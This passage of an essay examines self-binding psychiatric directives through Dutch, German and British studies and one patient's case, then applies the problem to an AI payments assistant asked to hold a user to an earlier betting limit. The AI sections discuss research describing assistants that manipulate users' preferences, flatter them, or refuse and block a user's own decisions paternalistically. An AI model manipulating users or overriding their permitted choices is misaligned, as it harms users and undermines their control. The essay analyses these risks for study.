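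Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% versus 25%). People who have been detained may better understand how late treatment harms them. But the people hurt most by detention may also be missing from a charity's mailing list, and only 16 opponents had ever been detained.

### Interviews in three countries

In a German study, Potthoff and colleagues interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and held a discussion with five academics. They recruited participants partly through self-help groups. Patients and relatives generally saw early admission as help, even if it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication. One patient disagreed and said of such treatment, "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak". People in every group worried that a lower threshold could lead to more coercion, and thought a directive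 would do little good in a hospital without enough trained staff.

German law would not have enforced such a directive for anyone in that study, so their answers were hypothetical. Dutch researchers had done similar interview studies before the Netherlands had a law on such directives. The people they interviewed valued timely treatment but feared being pressured when signing and being admitted too early.

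Scholten and colleagues compared recent German, Dutch and British research and found much agreement. Participants in all three countries thought that directives could prevent harms that patients had defined for themselves, shorten admissions, and relieve relatives of hard decisions. Participants also worried about pressure, lost documents and disputes over capacity. They rarely raised objections common in the philosophical literature, such as doubts about whether an earlier self may bind a later one or whether consent can expire.

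Those objections may still matter. A patient can suffer from an outdated consent without describing it that way, and people who dislike the whole idea have little reason to agree to an hour-long interview. The comparison is also not an independent check, because the teams that ran the studies agreed on its results among themselves.

British and Dutch participants worried more than German ones about finding a hospital bed. In 2021 there were 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in Germany, 0.79 in the Netherlands and 0.34 in the United Kingdom. A shortage of beds is an ethical problem as well as a practical one, because admitting P early might take a bed from someone who is already much more ill.

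Announcing this research, Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reported the researchers' conclusion that the benefits of self-binding directives "clearly outweigh the risks". Most participants thought so, but showing that patients benefit on balance would require evidence about admissions, losses and mistakes, which interviews cannot provide.

### Eighteen directives in the first Dutch year

In a debate before the Dutch law on these directives passed, a speaker in the lower house of parliament noted that, according to the minister, it had not been possible to experiment first (Tweede Kamer, 2005). Parliament settled for a firm agreement to evaluate the law after two years.

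*Verslag van bevindingen met het instrument Zelfbinding*, a report by the Dutch health inspectorate (Inspectie voor de Gezondheidszorg), gives the first year's results. The inspectorate received 18 directives in 2008, from ten men and eight women aged between 20 and 69. The courts granted one authorisation on the basis of a directive. Another of the 18 patients went into hospital four times under emergency orders.

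Many of the documents had faults. Three asked for treatment lasting longer than the legal maximum of six weeks, and two set no limit. Five lacked a required signature or had one the inspectors could not identify. Some described the treatment only as "medication", or as "admission and necessary treatment", which would let a doctor give almost any treatment.

More worryingly, clinicians seemed to have written four of the directives, which did not use the word "I". In two cases a psychiatrist had certified that the patient understood the document when the patient already seemed to have the symptoms it listed. The inspectors doubted that a psychiatrist could issue a certificate then. One of these two patients called the directive patronising. These are only a few cases from the first year of a complicated law, but they show that a directive can be signed and certified without much evidence that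 the patient wanted the arrangement.

The inspectors also sent questionnaires to 17 patients, and nine replied. Two of them had already received treatment in line with their directives, apparently without a court order, and both were satisfied. Three feared that the procedure would be too slow and that they would be admitted too late. Six of 16 psychiatrists replied. They valued the calm discussion that a directive requires. They also said that patients could take more risks when well, for example by reducing a drug with bad side effects, because there was a plan if it went wrong. This benefit is rarely discussed in the ethical literature. The inspectors expected the use of directives to grow little unless the rules became simpler.

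*Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), the Dutch health ministry's annual monitoring report, puts the number of authorisations based on a self-binding directive at about three a month, up from two. The courts issued 15,655 care authorisations in 2023, so directives accounted for roughly one in 430. In the same year, 757 patients received time to write their own plan for avoiding compulsory care after a procedure had begun, about twenty times the number of authorisations based on a directive.

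Court figures don't include directives that work without a judge. A policy expert told van Melle and colleagues, who interviewed Dutch patients and professionals between 2020 and 2021, that having a directive gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment at home. Others may have reread theirs and agreed to go into hospital. The number of court authorisations is therefore only the minimum number of directives that had an effect, and nobody seems to know the total.

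### Why so few people have one

Van Melle and colleagues looked for people with personal experience of enforceable directives. Despite great effort, they found only seven patients, along with 13 professionals and the policy expert. Patients and professionals often said that too few professionals know about directives, so patients may not hear of them. One patient was shocked that the option had existed for so long before anyone mentioned it. Some clinicians thought their patients lacked the insight or motivation to write a directive. Psychiatrists had told another patient that drafting one takes a lot of work and doesn't always help.

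The court procedure can be too slow for care under a directive to start in time. According to the ministry's figures, preparing a petition for a first-time care authorisation took an average of 27.7 days in 2023, counted from when the patient learned of the procedure. Courts then took just under 13 days on average to rule on petitions of all kinds. A patient might therefore wait about forty days, though a case based on a directive could go faster. A nurse practitioner described one such case in which everybody, including the court, agreed that the patient needed care immediately. The authorisation should have taken three days but did not arrive in time. Van Melle and colleagues suggest letting the patient's psychiatrist and a trusted person apply together, with a judge hearing the patient and deciding within 24 hours.

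The problems with the two Dutch laws on compulsory care extend beyond directives. The first official evaluation of the laws, quoted in a letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that they had largely failed to be accessible and workable.

Some participants also seemed to expect the law to allow earlier intervention than it does. One patient said that her directive made it easier to admit her, because she never becomes dangerous enough for ordinary commitment. A psychiatrist described a patient's directive as a way to act before the standard of serious harm was met. But under the 2020 Act the judge must still find serious harm, so patients who sign a directive to allow earlier intervention may not get it unless the judge interprets harm very broadly.

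Patients who had directives described benefits. One found it less humiliating to have drawn up a plan than to have a measure imposed on her, and said, "I felt less small". Professionals said that discussing the document had improved their relationships with patients. A psychologist described a patient who took longer to recover the longer she waited for medication, sometimes twice as long. Because she had asked for it in advance, she got it sooner.

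There were also failures. One woman wanted medication as soon as she entered hospital, but the community team did not tell the ward about her directive until a week later. In another case, a patient's sister reported that an episode was beginning, and staff replied, "We saw her yesterday and there was nothing wrong". Within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. A man had asked for biperiden instead of an antipsychotic. Staff probably refused because biperiden, which is mainly used to treat the side effects of antipsychotics, would not have treated his psychosis. He concluded that they were saving money and said that after twenty years he was done with them.

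That last case shows why a clinician should say, when the directive is being drafted, which requests a hospital will not follow. A disagreement then is easier for the patient to bear than a refusal on the ward that feels like a broken promise.

These accounts also warrant some caution. Professionals forwarded the invitations, so they probably missed any patient whose directive had gone badly and who had left the clinic. Three of the seven patients worked in mental health services, helping other patients.

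### What a directive costs to write

The best figures for staff time come from the London pilot, where Stephenson and colleagues recorded just under two hours per document for the drafting session and meeting combined. Two clinicians usually attended the meeting, most often a consultant psychiatrist and a care coordinator. Each document therefore took a little more than three hours of staff time, excluding time spent filing it, sending out copies or helping people who never finished theirs.

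Suppose Ruth's document takes four hours to write and her team spends an hour a year reviewing it. Over five years that is nine hours, or little more than one working day. Shortening a single admission by a week would very probably save more time than that. The researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect early admission to shorten stays, but this is still an expectation. Stephenson and colleagues also cite economic analyses that found advance documents cost-effective, though those documents did not include a request for force.

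However, a community team spends time on the directive while Ruth is well, and a hospital benefits when she goes home early. The consultant also spends hours on it that would otherwise go to patients who are ill now. A service that wants these documents has to set aside time for them, as the pilot did by paying for a supporter from outside the team.

### Jessica's directive

In 2026 Stephenson and colleagues published what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. They call her Jessica. She is a widow in her fifties with two dependent children and has had bipolar disorder for several decades. Before the pilot she had been in hospital four times, once under detention. Her most severe mania came during a high-pressure job, and severe depression followed. After another episode in 2019 she left one job and lost another. Her community team suggested that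 she join the pilot when she was about to start a new job, and she wanted quick help in the next episode so that she could keep the job.

Jessica prepared a draft online with the independent supporter, then met her consultant, the supporter and a relative to finish it. The others stopped the meeting when they noticed how low her mood was, although she still had basic decision-making capacity. Her depression deepened, and a team that provides intensive care at home took over. Clinicians thought talking about crisis services may have made it easier for her to ask for this help.

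When she had recovered, they met again. She added a note that she was less depressed and thinking more clearly, and a consultant psychiatrist recorded an assessment of her capacity. She listed her signs of mania, which included heavy spending, sleeplessness and inviting strangers into her life. She asked for clonazepam and a higher dose of quetiapine, the antipsychotic she already took. She warned against olanzapine, because when manic she stops taking it for fear of gaining weight. She also refused electroconvulsive therapy. She had never had it, but a relative had, and she did not like the idea.

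The researchers asked her what professionals should do if she contradicted the document when ill. She said they should follow it, because writing it was "me being my best friend, and me being my own carer". The document was finished in August 2021.

Around the end of 2022 she became manic. At first she still agreed with her plan and was willing to work with the professionals on her care, but as her symptoms grew she rejected the plan. She argued that it was invalid because she had written it while depressed, and that the professionals should listen to what she wanted now.

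Her objection was clever and partly true. The clinicians could answer it because the record showed that the team had stopped when she was depressed and resumed when she was better. Her own note, the psychiatrist's assessment and her description of how she behaves without capacity also supported the directive. If the team had continued in that first meeting to save time, her objection would have been a good one. The delay of a few weeks probably strengthened the directive more than any of its wording did.

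Professionals assessed the woman at home and detained her under the Mental Health Act. A psychiatrist from the home treatment team, who used the document in the assessment, later said that the woman's own words had been especially helpful. Her concern about her children had helped the team, her relatives and her friends decide whether she needed to go into hospital.

In October 2023, almost a year after her detention, Jessica had recovered and talked to the researchers again. She compared her mania to another personality taking over. She kept the self-binding part of her directive and still wanted professionals to follow the wishes she had expressed when well, and if necessary to override those she expressed when ill.

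Jessica's case is the clearest evidence so far that somebody can ask for compulsion, refuse it in the crisis with a plausible argument, and approve of it after recovery. But it is one case, which the researchers chose because she had a document in place when she relapsed, could be interviewed within the study period, and was keen to tell her story. Someone who felt betrayed by her directive would have been less likely to volunteer. The same team designed the document, ran the pilot and reported the case, and the lead author analysed Jessica's interviews.

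The case also cannot show that the directive brought Jessica into hospital earlier. She had written that she needed to be there when she was "psychotically manic", and by that stage a patient may well meet the ordinary criteria for detention, which she had to meet anyway. P wants help long before that point, and nobody has yet published a case that tests a request like his.

Getting clinicians to use the document was also difficult. At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica's crisis, but only two used it to plan her treatment, both psychiatrists from a team with colleagues in the project. The document was mentioned in the notes of only two meetings, the assessment for detention and a ward round where Jessica brought it up herself. Stephenson and colleagues attribute the difficulty to problems with clinicians' awareness of the document and their access to it. Jessica was pleased that anyone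 had used it at all, though a patient who had given up part of her freedom in exchange for a promise of early help might reasonably be angrier.

### Trials of documents that do not bind

Compared with Ulysses contracts, researchers have studied psychiatric advance directives and joint crisis plans much more rigorously, though neither type of document includes consent to force. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to write a document or receive the usual care, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the document.

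In 2013, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues published a large trial of joint crisis plans in England, with 569 participants. Over 18 months, 18% of those offered a plan were detained, compared with 20% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Stephenson and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that the main obstacle is getting clinicians to engage with the documents, and Jessica's crisis supports the same conclusion.

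A French trial had a better result. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, tested directives that patients wrote with the help of peer workers, who have experienced mental illness. According to a summary by the National Empowerment Center, an American organisation, the trial included 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been compulsorily admitted before. Half received the help. Within a year, about 27% of that group and 40% of the control group were compulsorily admitted again.

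Two reviews that pooled such trials reached similar figures. Mark de Jong and colleagues estimated in 2016 that advance statements reduce the risk of compulsory admission by about 23%, and Emma Molyneaux and colleagues estimated in 2019 that crisis planning reduces it by about 25%. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026) use the 25% figure as an upper limit in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, which describes how a London mental health trust now offers these documents in ordinary care and employs senior professionals to help patients write them.

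These percentages are not evidence in favour of self-binding directives, because the trials count a compulsory admission as a failure, while a patient who signs a self-binding directive is requesting one in advance. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, doctors might detain 40 patients without directives for an average of six weeks, late in their episodes, and 50 patients with directives for an average of three weeks, early on. The trial would show 25% more compulsory admissions among patients with directives, although they spent a total of 150 weeks in detention instead of 240, and perhaps kept more of their jobs.

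The count of compulsory admissions could also mislead in the other direction. A fall would be a success if directives had persuaded patients to come in voluntarily. But the count would not rise if staff lost every directive, and the trial could not distinguish that from directives that worked without causing harm.

Days in hospital would be a better measure. *Joint Crisis Plans and Crisis Cards in Inpatient Psychiatric Treatment* (2023) describes a trial in five German hospitals that compared joint crisis plans with simpler crisis cards. Its main hypothesis was that the plans would reduce the total time patients spent in hospital, voluntarily or not. An early short admission would count in a directive's favour on this measure. But a patient can lose her job despite a short stay, or lose her savings during an episode spent entirely at home.

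A fair trial would need to count the harms that each patient had written the directive to prevent. For Ruth these are losing her job and frightening her children, and for P they might include losing his flat. Everyone in the trial would have to want a self-binding directive. Half would receive one, and half an ordinary crisis plan. The researchers would also have to record how often doctors detained someone who was not becoming ill, or who could still decide, because counting only the harms prevented would leave out these mistakes.

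As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled study of self-binding directives, partly because a trial would have to be large. If 40% of relapsing patients with ordinary plans suffered the harm they feared, and directives reduced this to 25%, researchers would need about 150 relapsing patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In the London pilot, 23 of 36 people accepted the offer of a document. At that rate, researchers would have to approach about 470 people to enrol 300, and more because some would not relapse.

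### How many patients later approve

Researchers have asked many patients what they thought of their forced treatment afterward, though almost none had requested it in advance. The share who approve varies widely. Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After one month, between 39% and 71% thought their admission had been right, depending on the country. After three months, between 46% and 86% did. In an earlier English study led by Priebe, 40% of the patients whom researchers could still interview after a year considered their admission justified.

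Gareth Owen and colleagues studied patients in London who had lacked the capacity to decide about treatment. Of those who had regained it a month later, about 83% approved of the decisions others had made for them. This group was small, but it resembles P and Ruth more closely than the European samples do, because P and Ruth also regain capacity between episodes.

These rates matter for the earlier question of how sure doctors must be that a patient will approve. If the chance of approval is 83%, detention is the better choice even when wrongly detaining someone is almost five times as bad as wrongly leaving them at home. If it is 40%, detention is the better choice only when wrongly detaining someone is at most two thirds as bad as wrongly leaving them at home. For most people, the English figure would count against detaining a patient based on expected approval alone.

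Someone who has asked for detention in advance will probably approve of it afterwards more often than the average patient, because people who hated every admission and would never want another don't sign. Ordinary commitment detains those people too, which is one of the best arguments for using directives instead. But nobody has measured how often people who signed approve, and Jessica's approval is only one example, so it can't be used to estimate the rate. What Ruth said after each of her four episodes is better evidence about her than any average.

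Questionnaires can also make approval look simpler than it is. Jessica approved of her detention but not of everything about it. The assessment frightened her, partly because so many people came into her home. When she revised her document, she asked that the police come only if needed, because of how their presence affected her and her children.

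## Should an AI system hold a user to earlier instructions?

People now give AI systems standing instructions and sometimes want to drop them later. Suppose Martin has an AI assistant that manages his payments. On Monday he tells it to refuse transfers to a betting site, even if he asks for one later. On Friday he asks it to send the site £200.

The assistant could respond in four ways. It could remind him of Monday's instruction and make the transfer if he confirms. It could wait two days and then make the transfer unless he cancels. It could decline to help, which leaves him free to send the money himself through his bank's app. Or it could block him, for example by freezing his card or moving his savings out of reach until the end of the month.

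On Monday Martin asked the assistant to decline. Reminding him or delaying would do less than he asked, and blocking would do more. If the assistant were his only way to reach his money, declining would have the same effect as blocking.

### What the makers' rules would do

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's (OpenAI, 2025). A model should follow every instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one or with "a later instruction at the same authority". Martin gave both of his instructions as the user, so Friday's replaces Monday's. On a literal reading, the words "even if I ask" make no difference. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, links to a December 2025 edition, so the current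 wording may differ.

The assistant could also lose Monday's instruction. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT drops part of a very long conversation and that the user may not know which part. An assistant that has lost the message can't even remind him of it. Most of the professionals in Jessica's crisis didn't use her document either, so in both settings a promise to follow earlier wishes depends on somebody storing them where the assistant or the professionals will find them.

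A developer could give Monday's instruction more force. If the company behind the payments app lets users switch on a betting limit and includes that limit in its instructions to the AI, the limit takes priority over anything Martin types on Friday. The company is then the second party that Schelling thought a binding promise needs.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model, Claude. As of June 2026, it also let companies that build on Claude stop their users from changing its behaviour. It notes that one person can be both builder and user. If Martin wrote his own payments app around Claude, he could set the limit as its builder and be subject to it as its user, though he could also remove the limit on Friday night by rewriting the app.

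Without such an arrangement, the constitution mainly supports reminding the user of the earlier instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. In Martin's case, Claude would mention Monday's instruction and then send the money. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to accept only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Martin presumably did reflect on Monday, which gives his earlier instruction some weight, but it's hard to read this guidance as permission to refuse him.

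### The case for doing what he asks now

There are good reasons for an AI system to follow a user's latest instruction. People constantly change their requests, and they rarely mean the old ones to bind them. Suppose a million people each change ten standing instructions a year, about grocery orders or meeting times, and an assistant mistakes one change in a hundred for a lapse it should resist. It would wrongly refuse people 100,000 times a year. Psychiatry avoids this problem because a self-binding directive takes hours to write and few people have one.

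Martin also knows things on Friday that the assistant doesn't, because it sees little of his life beyond his messages and payments. The site may hold winnings that he can withdraw only after a small deposit. He may have written Monday's message in anger after one bad football result, or spent Wednesday evening talking it over with his wife.

Martin is also an adult whom nobody suspects of lacking decision-making capacity. Even for P and Ruth, the arguments for overriding a refusal made with capacity supported only brief and limited measures. Martin bears the losses himself, and people are free to spend their own money badly.

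The scale of AI systems is a further reason not to override what users say. A psychiatrist who misjudges what Ruth really wants makes that mistake with one patient. If a company trains a model to set aside what people say and follow the model's estimate of what they would want on reflection, any flaw in how it makes that estimate recurs in every conversation, and users can't correct it by objecting.

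These are strong reasons for a default, but not a complete answer, because Martin was also the present user on Monday. A company that never lets anyone set a lasting limit overrides what he wanted that day. Howell, Diamond and Wikler made the same point about doctors who refuse to enter into a Ulysses contract. At the least, the assistant should tell him on Monday what it will do on Friday. If it accepts his instruction without comment and then drops it at the first request, he has lost the chance to ask his bank or his brother for something firmer.

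### Preferences that change

The conflict is also a technical problem, because engineers have to specify what a system should aim at. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case much like Martin's. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

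Engineers commonly describe an AI system's aim with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and the system looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues also let the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions change, and these determine which reward function applies. An action can therefore change both the situation and the person who judges it. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

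Martin's case is ambiguous in this sense. Here are invented scores for holding him to Monday's instruction and for releasing him from it.

| | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| By Monday's preferences | +10 | −20 |
| By Friday's preferences | −15 | +5 |
| Sum | −5 | −15 |

The assistant should hold Martin according to his Monday preferences alone and release him according to his Friday preferences alone. If the two are added as a compromise, the result depends on how strongly he dislikes being held on Friday. If he scores it at −15, holding totals −5 and releasing totals −15, so the sum favours holding. If he scores it at −30, holding totals −20 and releasing still totals −15, so the sum favours releasing. The result changes once his score falls below −25.

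That makes the answer depend on how strongly he feels on Friday, and craving makes people feel strongly. The scores also need a common scale, which Martin's choices don't provide. If we double Friday's scores, to −30 and +10, he still prefers release on Friday, but the sum now favours release by ten points.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a different way of deciding which preferences should count. The table applies them to Martin.

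| Notion | Preferences that judge the transfer | Result on Friday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Monday's | Hold | Holds him even after a real change of mind |
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Release, unless later regret outweighs it | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Depends on how he comes to see it | Rewards shaping his final view |
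| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Release | Ignores later costs |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the assistant | Depends on an estimate of them | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, if the assistant leaves them unchanged | Release, if that doesn't affect what he wants | May rule out even a useful reminder |
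| Privileged reward | A set that somebody has chosen as correct | Whatever that set favours | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Depends on what counts as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if, under every reward function the person could have, the policy scores at least as well as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. In Martin's case, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means, so the rule is less neutral than it sounds.

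If inaction means that Martin has no assistant, he logs in and places the bet himself. Suppose that this scores −20 by Monday's preferences and, because logging in is a nuisance, only +4 by Friday's. Releasing him is then at least as good as inaction by both sets of preferences, and holding him is worse by Friday's, so the rule favours release. If inaction means that the assistant ignores the request and Martin has no other way to pay, it has the same result as holding him. Release then fails because Monday's preferences rate it lower than inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

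They conclude that all eight notions either risk influence the person wouldn't want or are too cautious to be much use. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe cases that call for opposite answers. Suppose that on Monday Martin was drunk and angry, and told the assistant to refuse any transfer to his sister, even if he asked for one later. On Friday, sober, he wants to help with her rent. The scores could be identical to those in the betting case, but hardly anyone would hold him to Monday's instruction. The scores don't show whether he was thinking clearly on Monday or on Friday. A rule that always enforced the earlier document would have a similar problem, because it would enforce one that P signed while manic.

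The model also omits an important fact. On Monday Martin preferred not to bet, and he also said which of his preferences should prevail if they changed. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can express such a wish only indirectly, and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences. The calculation could then include Monday's "even if I ask". That still wouldn't show that Monday's wish should prevail, because on Friday he may also have a wish about which preference should prevail.

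### Training a system on later approval

A company might try to resolve this by training the assistant to do whatever users such as Martin approve of afterwards, much as Stone proposed to judge psychiatric commitment by whether patients were later thankful.

Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story to show why this is risky. Her assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up content, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

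Suppose a company scores Martin's assistant by whether he is happy with it a month later. If the assistant declines the transfer, there is a 60% chance that he will be happy with it. If it sends the money and says no more about it, he regrets the loss and the chance is 40%. If it sends the money and spends the month assuring him that betting is a harmless treat, the chance is 75%. Training on this score would favour sending the money and reassuring him, although nobody at the company intended that.

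The same pressure could equally favour holding him to his earlier instructions. If the assistant declined and then told him every few days how close he had come to ruin, perhaps 90% of users like him would be grateful, and the company might take that as proof that people want to be held to their earlier instructions. Retrospective endorsement has the same weakness in psychiatry, since treatment can produce the gratitude that seems to justify it, but a ward doesn't automatically adjust what its nurses say to get more thanks from patients.

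Some of this already happens in a milder form. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this method can reward a model for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. They see chatbots' tendency to agree with users as a likely example.

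Scoring the system only on short-term results removes some of the incentive to influence users. In another of their examples, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step loses 100 points because Bob dislikes it, and each later step earns 100 because he has come to enjoy the material. The influence therefore raises the total score only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. But some harmful influence raises the score immediately. Misleading headlines win clicks today and lose the reader's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss into account. An assistant scored only on Friday's results would send Martin's money, because he is pleased on Friday.

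Martin's later opinion is still worth having. It would be better evidence if somebody other than the assistant asked for it, and if the company kept his answers out of the assistant's training. Even then, the assistant would have been talking to him for a month, which could have influenced his opinion.

### Telling a lapse from a change of mind

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the choice between a user's earlier and current values the Anchoring Problem. Lang describes an AI advisor that helps each person live by their own values instead of recommending one moral theory to everyone. The advisor keeps one model of who the person is and another of who they want to become, and its advice aims to narrow the gap. Eventually the user rejects the advice and says the model of who they want to become is wrong. If the advisor "drops anchor" and keeps to the values the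 user started with, it may miss a real change, but if it "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever the user now says, it may go along with every lapse.

Lang distinguishes three explanations for such a disagreement. Martin might say he never minded betting and was only cross about one bad afternoon, in which case the advisor misunderstood him. He might say he no longer minds it because he now bets £20 a month with friends and enjoys it, which suggests that his values have changed. Or he might be giving in to temptation. The last case is hard to detect because a man who is giving in may also say, and even believe, that he has changed.

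Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor asks Martin what he was thinking on Monday, what has happened since, and why this occasion differs from others when he kept to a hard rule. A sudden and important change needs more explanation than a small one. If he feels he is betraying himself, he is probably giving in to temptation, but if Monday's worry now seems foreign to him, he has probably changed. The advisor gives the benefit of the doubt to the view he holds after deliberation but doesn't treat it as final, because people sometimes act better than their principles. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong.

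Lang's advisor can only decline to revise its picture of the user's values until it hears a good enough reason. It doesn't veto or coerce. This suggests that an assistant that handles money could distinguish between allowing an exception and cancelling the rule. It could send Friday's £200 and keep the limit in place for the following week. But Martin might then ask for an exception every Friday, like the man who wants to use a drug tonight and stop tomorrow.

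Co-reasoning also favours people who argue well. When Jessica was manic, she had a plausible argument against her directive, and her clinicians could answer it only because they had a careful record. Lang leaves open how to design an advisor for people with very little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussion, which would include many people in a psychiatric crisis.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right target for alignment. They think it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone's preferences when those preferences change or conflict between contexts. They would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job with standards that suit the job. They think the people affected should agree on those standards.

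For Martin, that means asking how a good bookkeeper would treat him. She would probably read him Monday's note and ask whether he was sure, and she might refuse to send the money herself, but she wouldn't freeze his card. If the app's makers published such a standard, he would know on Monday what to expect on Friday. Agreeing on one would be hard because the betting site, the bank and a charity for gamblers would each write a different one, and Martin may want a stricter bookkeeper than his neighbour does. A workable standard would probably let users choose how strict the assistant should be, up to some limit, but its makers would still have to decide when an earlier choice of strictness should hold.

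### How far the comparison with psychiatry goes

Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. The procedures for self-binding directives are an attempt to do this in an unusually hard case, so they are worth checking for parts that would work for a payments assistant.

Patients in the London pilot spent about two hours on a document, with a supporter and a clinician. Martin typed one sentence, which is weaker evidence that he meant to bind himself and may not have reflected his settled view. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices across several sessions within about two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same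 question changed 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Choosing who gets a kidney is very different from deciding whether to bet, but the study shows that a single answer can be a poor record of what someone thinks.

The app could therefore ask Martin to confirm the limit on Tuesday before it takes effect. If 15% of his answers depart from his settled view, and his lapses are independent of each other, he would both set and confirm a limit he didn't want only about 2% of the time. A confirmation screen could also show him the payee, the end date and how to lift the limit, but it wouldn't reveal whether a controlling partner was holding the phone. A private conversation with an independent supporter helps protect psychiatric patients from that kind of pressure, and an app has no equivalent.

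Martin almost certainly has decision-making capacity on Friday, and losing a bet is not evidence that he lacks it. An assistant that holds him to Monday's instruction is therefore enforcing the kind of arrangement that applies whether or not the person has capacity, which is the hardest kind to justify.

Some people who ask to lift a betting limit will be manic, and for them the comparison with P is close. But the assistant can't examine them, so it would have to infer incapacity from late messages and heavy spending. It would wrongly flag a person in love on holiday, as before, with no psychiatrist to correct it. A safer design would base the refusal entirely on what Martin agreed to and how little the refusal burdens him, and would never claim that he is incapable of deciding.

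**Trigger.** The payments assistant's trigger is clearer than Ruth's, because her warning signs are open to interpretation, while a transfer to a named site either is or isn't on Friday's list of requests. It works like the trigger for the man whose bank card went to his mother once he had spent a certain sum. Only borderline cases are difficult, such as when Martin wants to buy a charity raffle ticket or the site changes its name. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* asks models to follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as the letter, which would cover a new name for the same site. Stretching that principle to the raffle would be a mistake, because each extension replaces Martin's own decision with a guess about what he would want.

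A patient detained under a directive can expect an independent review by someone outside the treating team, in many legal systems a judge. Nobody is likely to hear Martin's appeal against a payments app. The company that runs the app may also have an interest in the outcome, since it might earn a fee on every transfer or profit from money that stays in his account. A hospital has no comparable reason to hold Ruth to her document.

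OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decides whether to send the contact a brief notice without details of the conversation.

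This feature has some parts of a directive, including a person chosen in advance and a human check before anything happens. It doesn't bind anyone, because users can remove their contact at any time, even during a crisis. OpenAI also defines the trigger, whereas P would write his own. The feature is closer to a joint crisis plan, and nobody has to use force to carry it out. A payments app could adapt the idea by letting Martin name his brother as the person who can lift the limit early. His brother would know things the assistant doesn't and could be reached by phone, although some people would rather lose £200 than discuss their betting with a relative.

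Like Ruth's directive, Martin's limit needs an end date. He also needs a way to end it early without having to persuade the assistant. The simplest is a cancellation that takes effect after a delay.

The reason is that people often give extra weight to the present. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it is close, without learning anything new. Suppose that Martin would get £30 worth of fun from a bet and lose £50 that he would later regret, and that he counts anything after today at half its value. On Friday, he weighs £30 of fun from a bet that day against a loss he counts as £25, so he wants to bet. For a bet on Sunday, he counts the fun as only £15 and the loss as £25, so he doesn't. If cancelling on Friday only opens the site from Sunday,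 he has little reason to cancel unless he has really changed his mind.

A two-day wait does him little harm if he has changed his mind, and the assistant doesn't need to work out which Martin is the real one. The delay can still fail, because he might cancel on Friday, expecting to be sensible on Sunday, and then bet on Sunday. A delay also works better for betting than for P's illness, because a craving usually passes in hours or days, while mania may last for months.

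The rule should also make an exception for new facts, as Gergel and Owen's model does for new clinical information. If closing his account at the site requires a final payment of £15, blocking the payment would defeat the purpose of the limit.

**Force and refusal.** To carry out Jessica's directive, professionals came into her home and detained her. If Martin's assistant declines to make the transfer, nobody touches him, and he can make it himself in a few minutes. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it means the assistant needs much less justification. The limit on his payments is closer to Ruth's sister holding her bank card for two weeks, which seemed reasonable to enforce even if Ruth refused while she had capacity, provided she had agreed to it beforehand.

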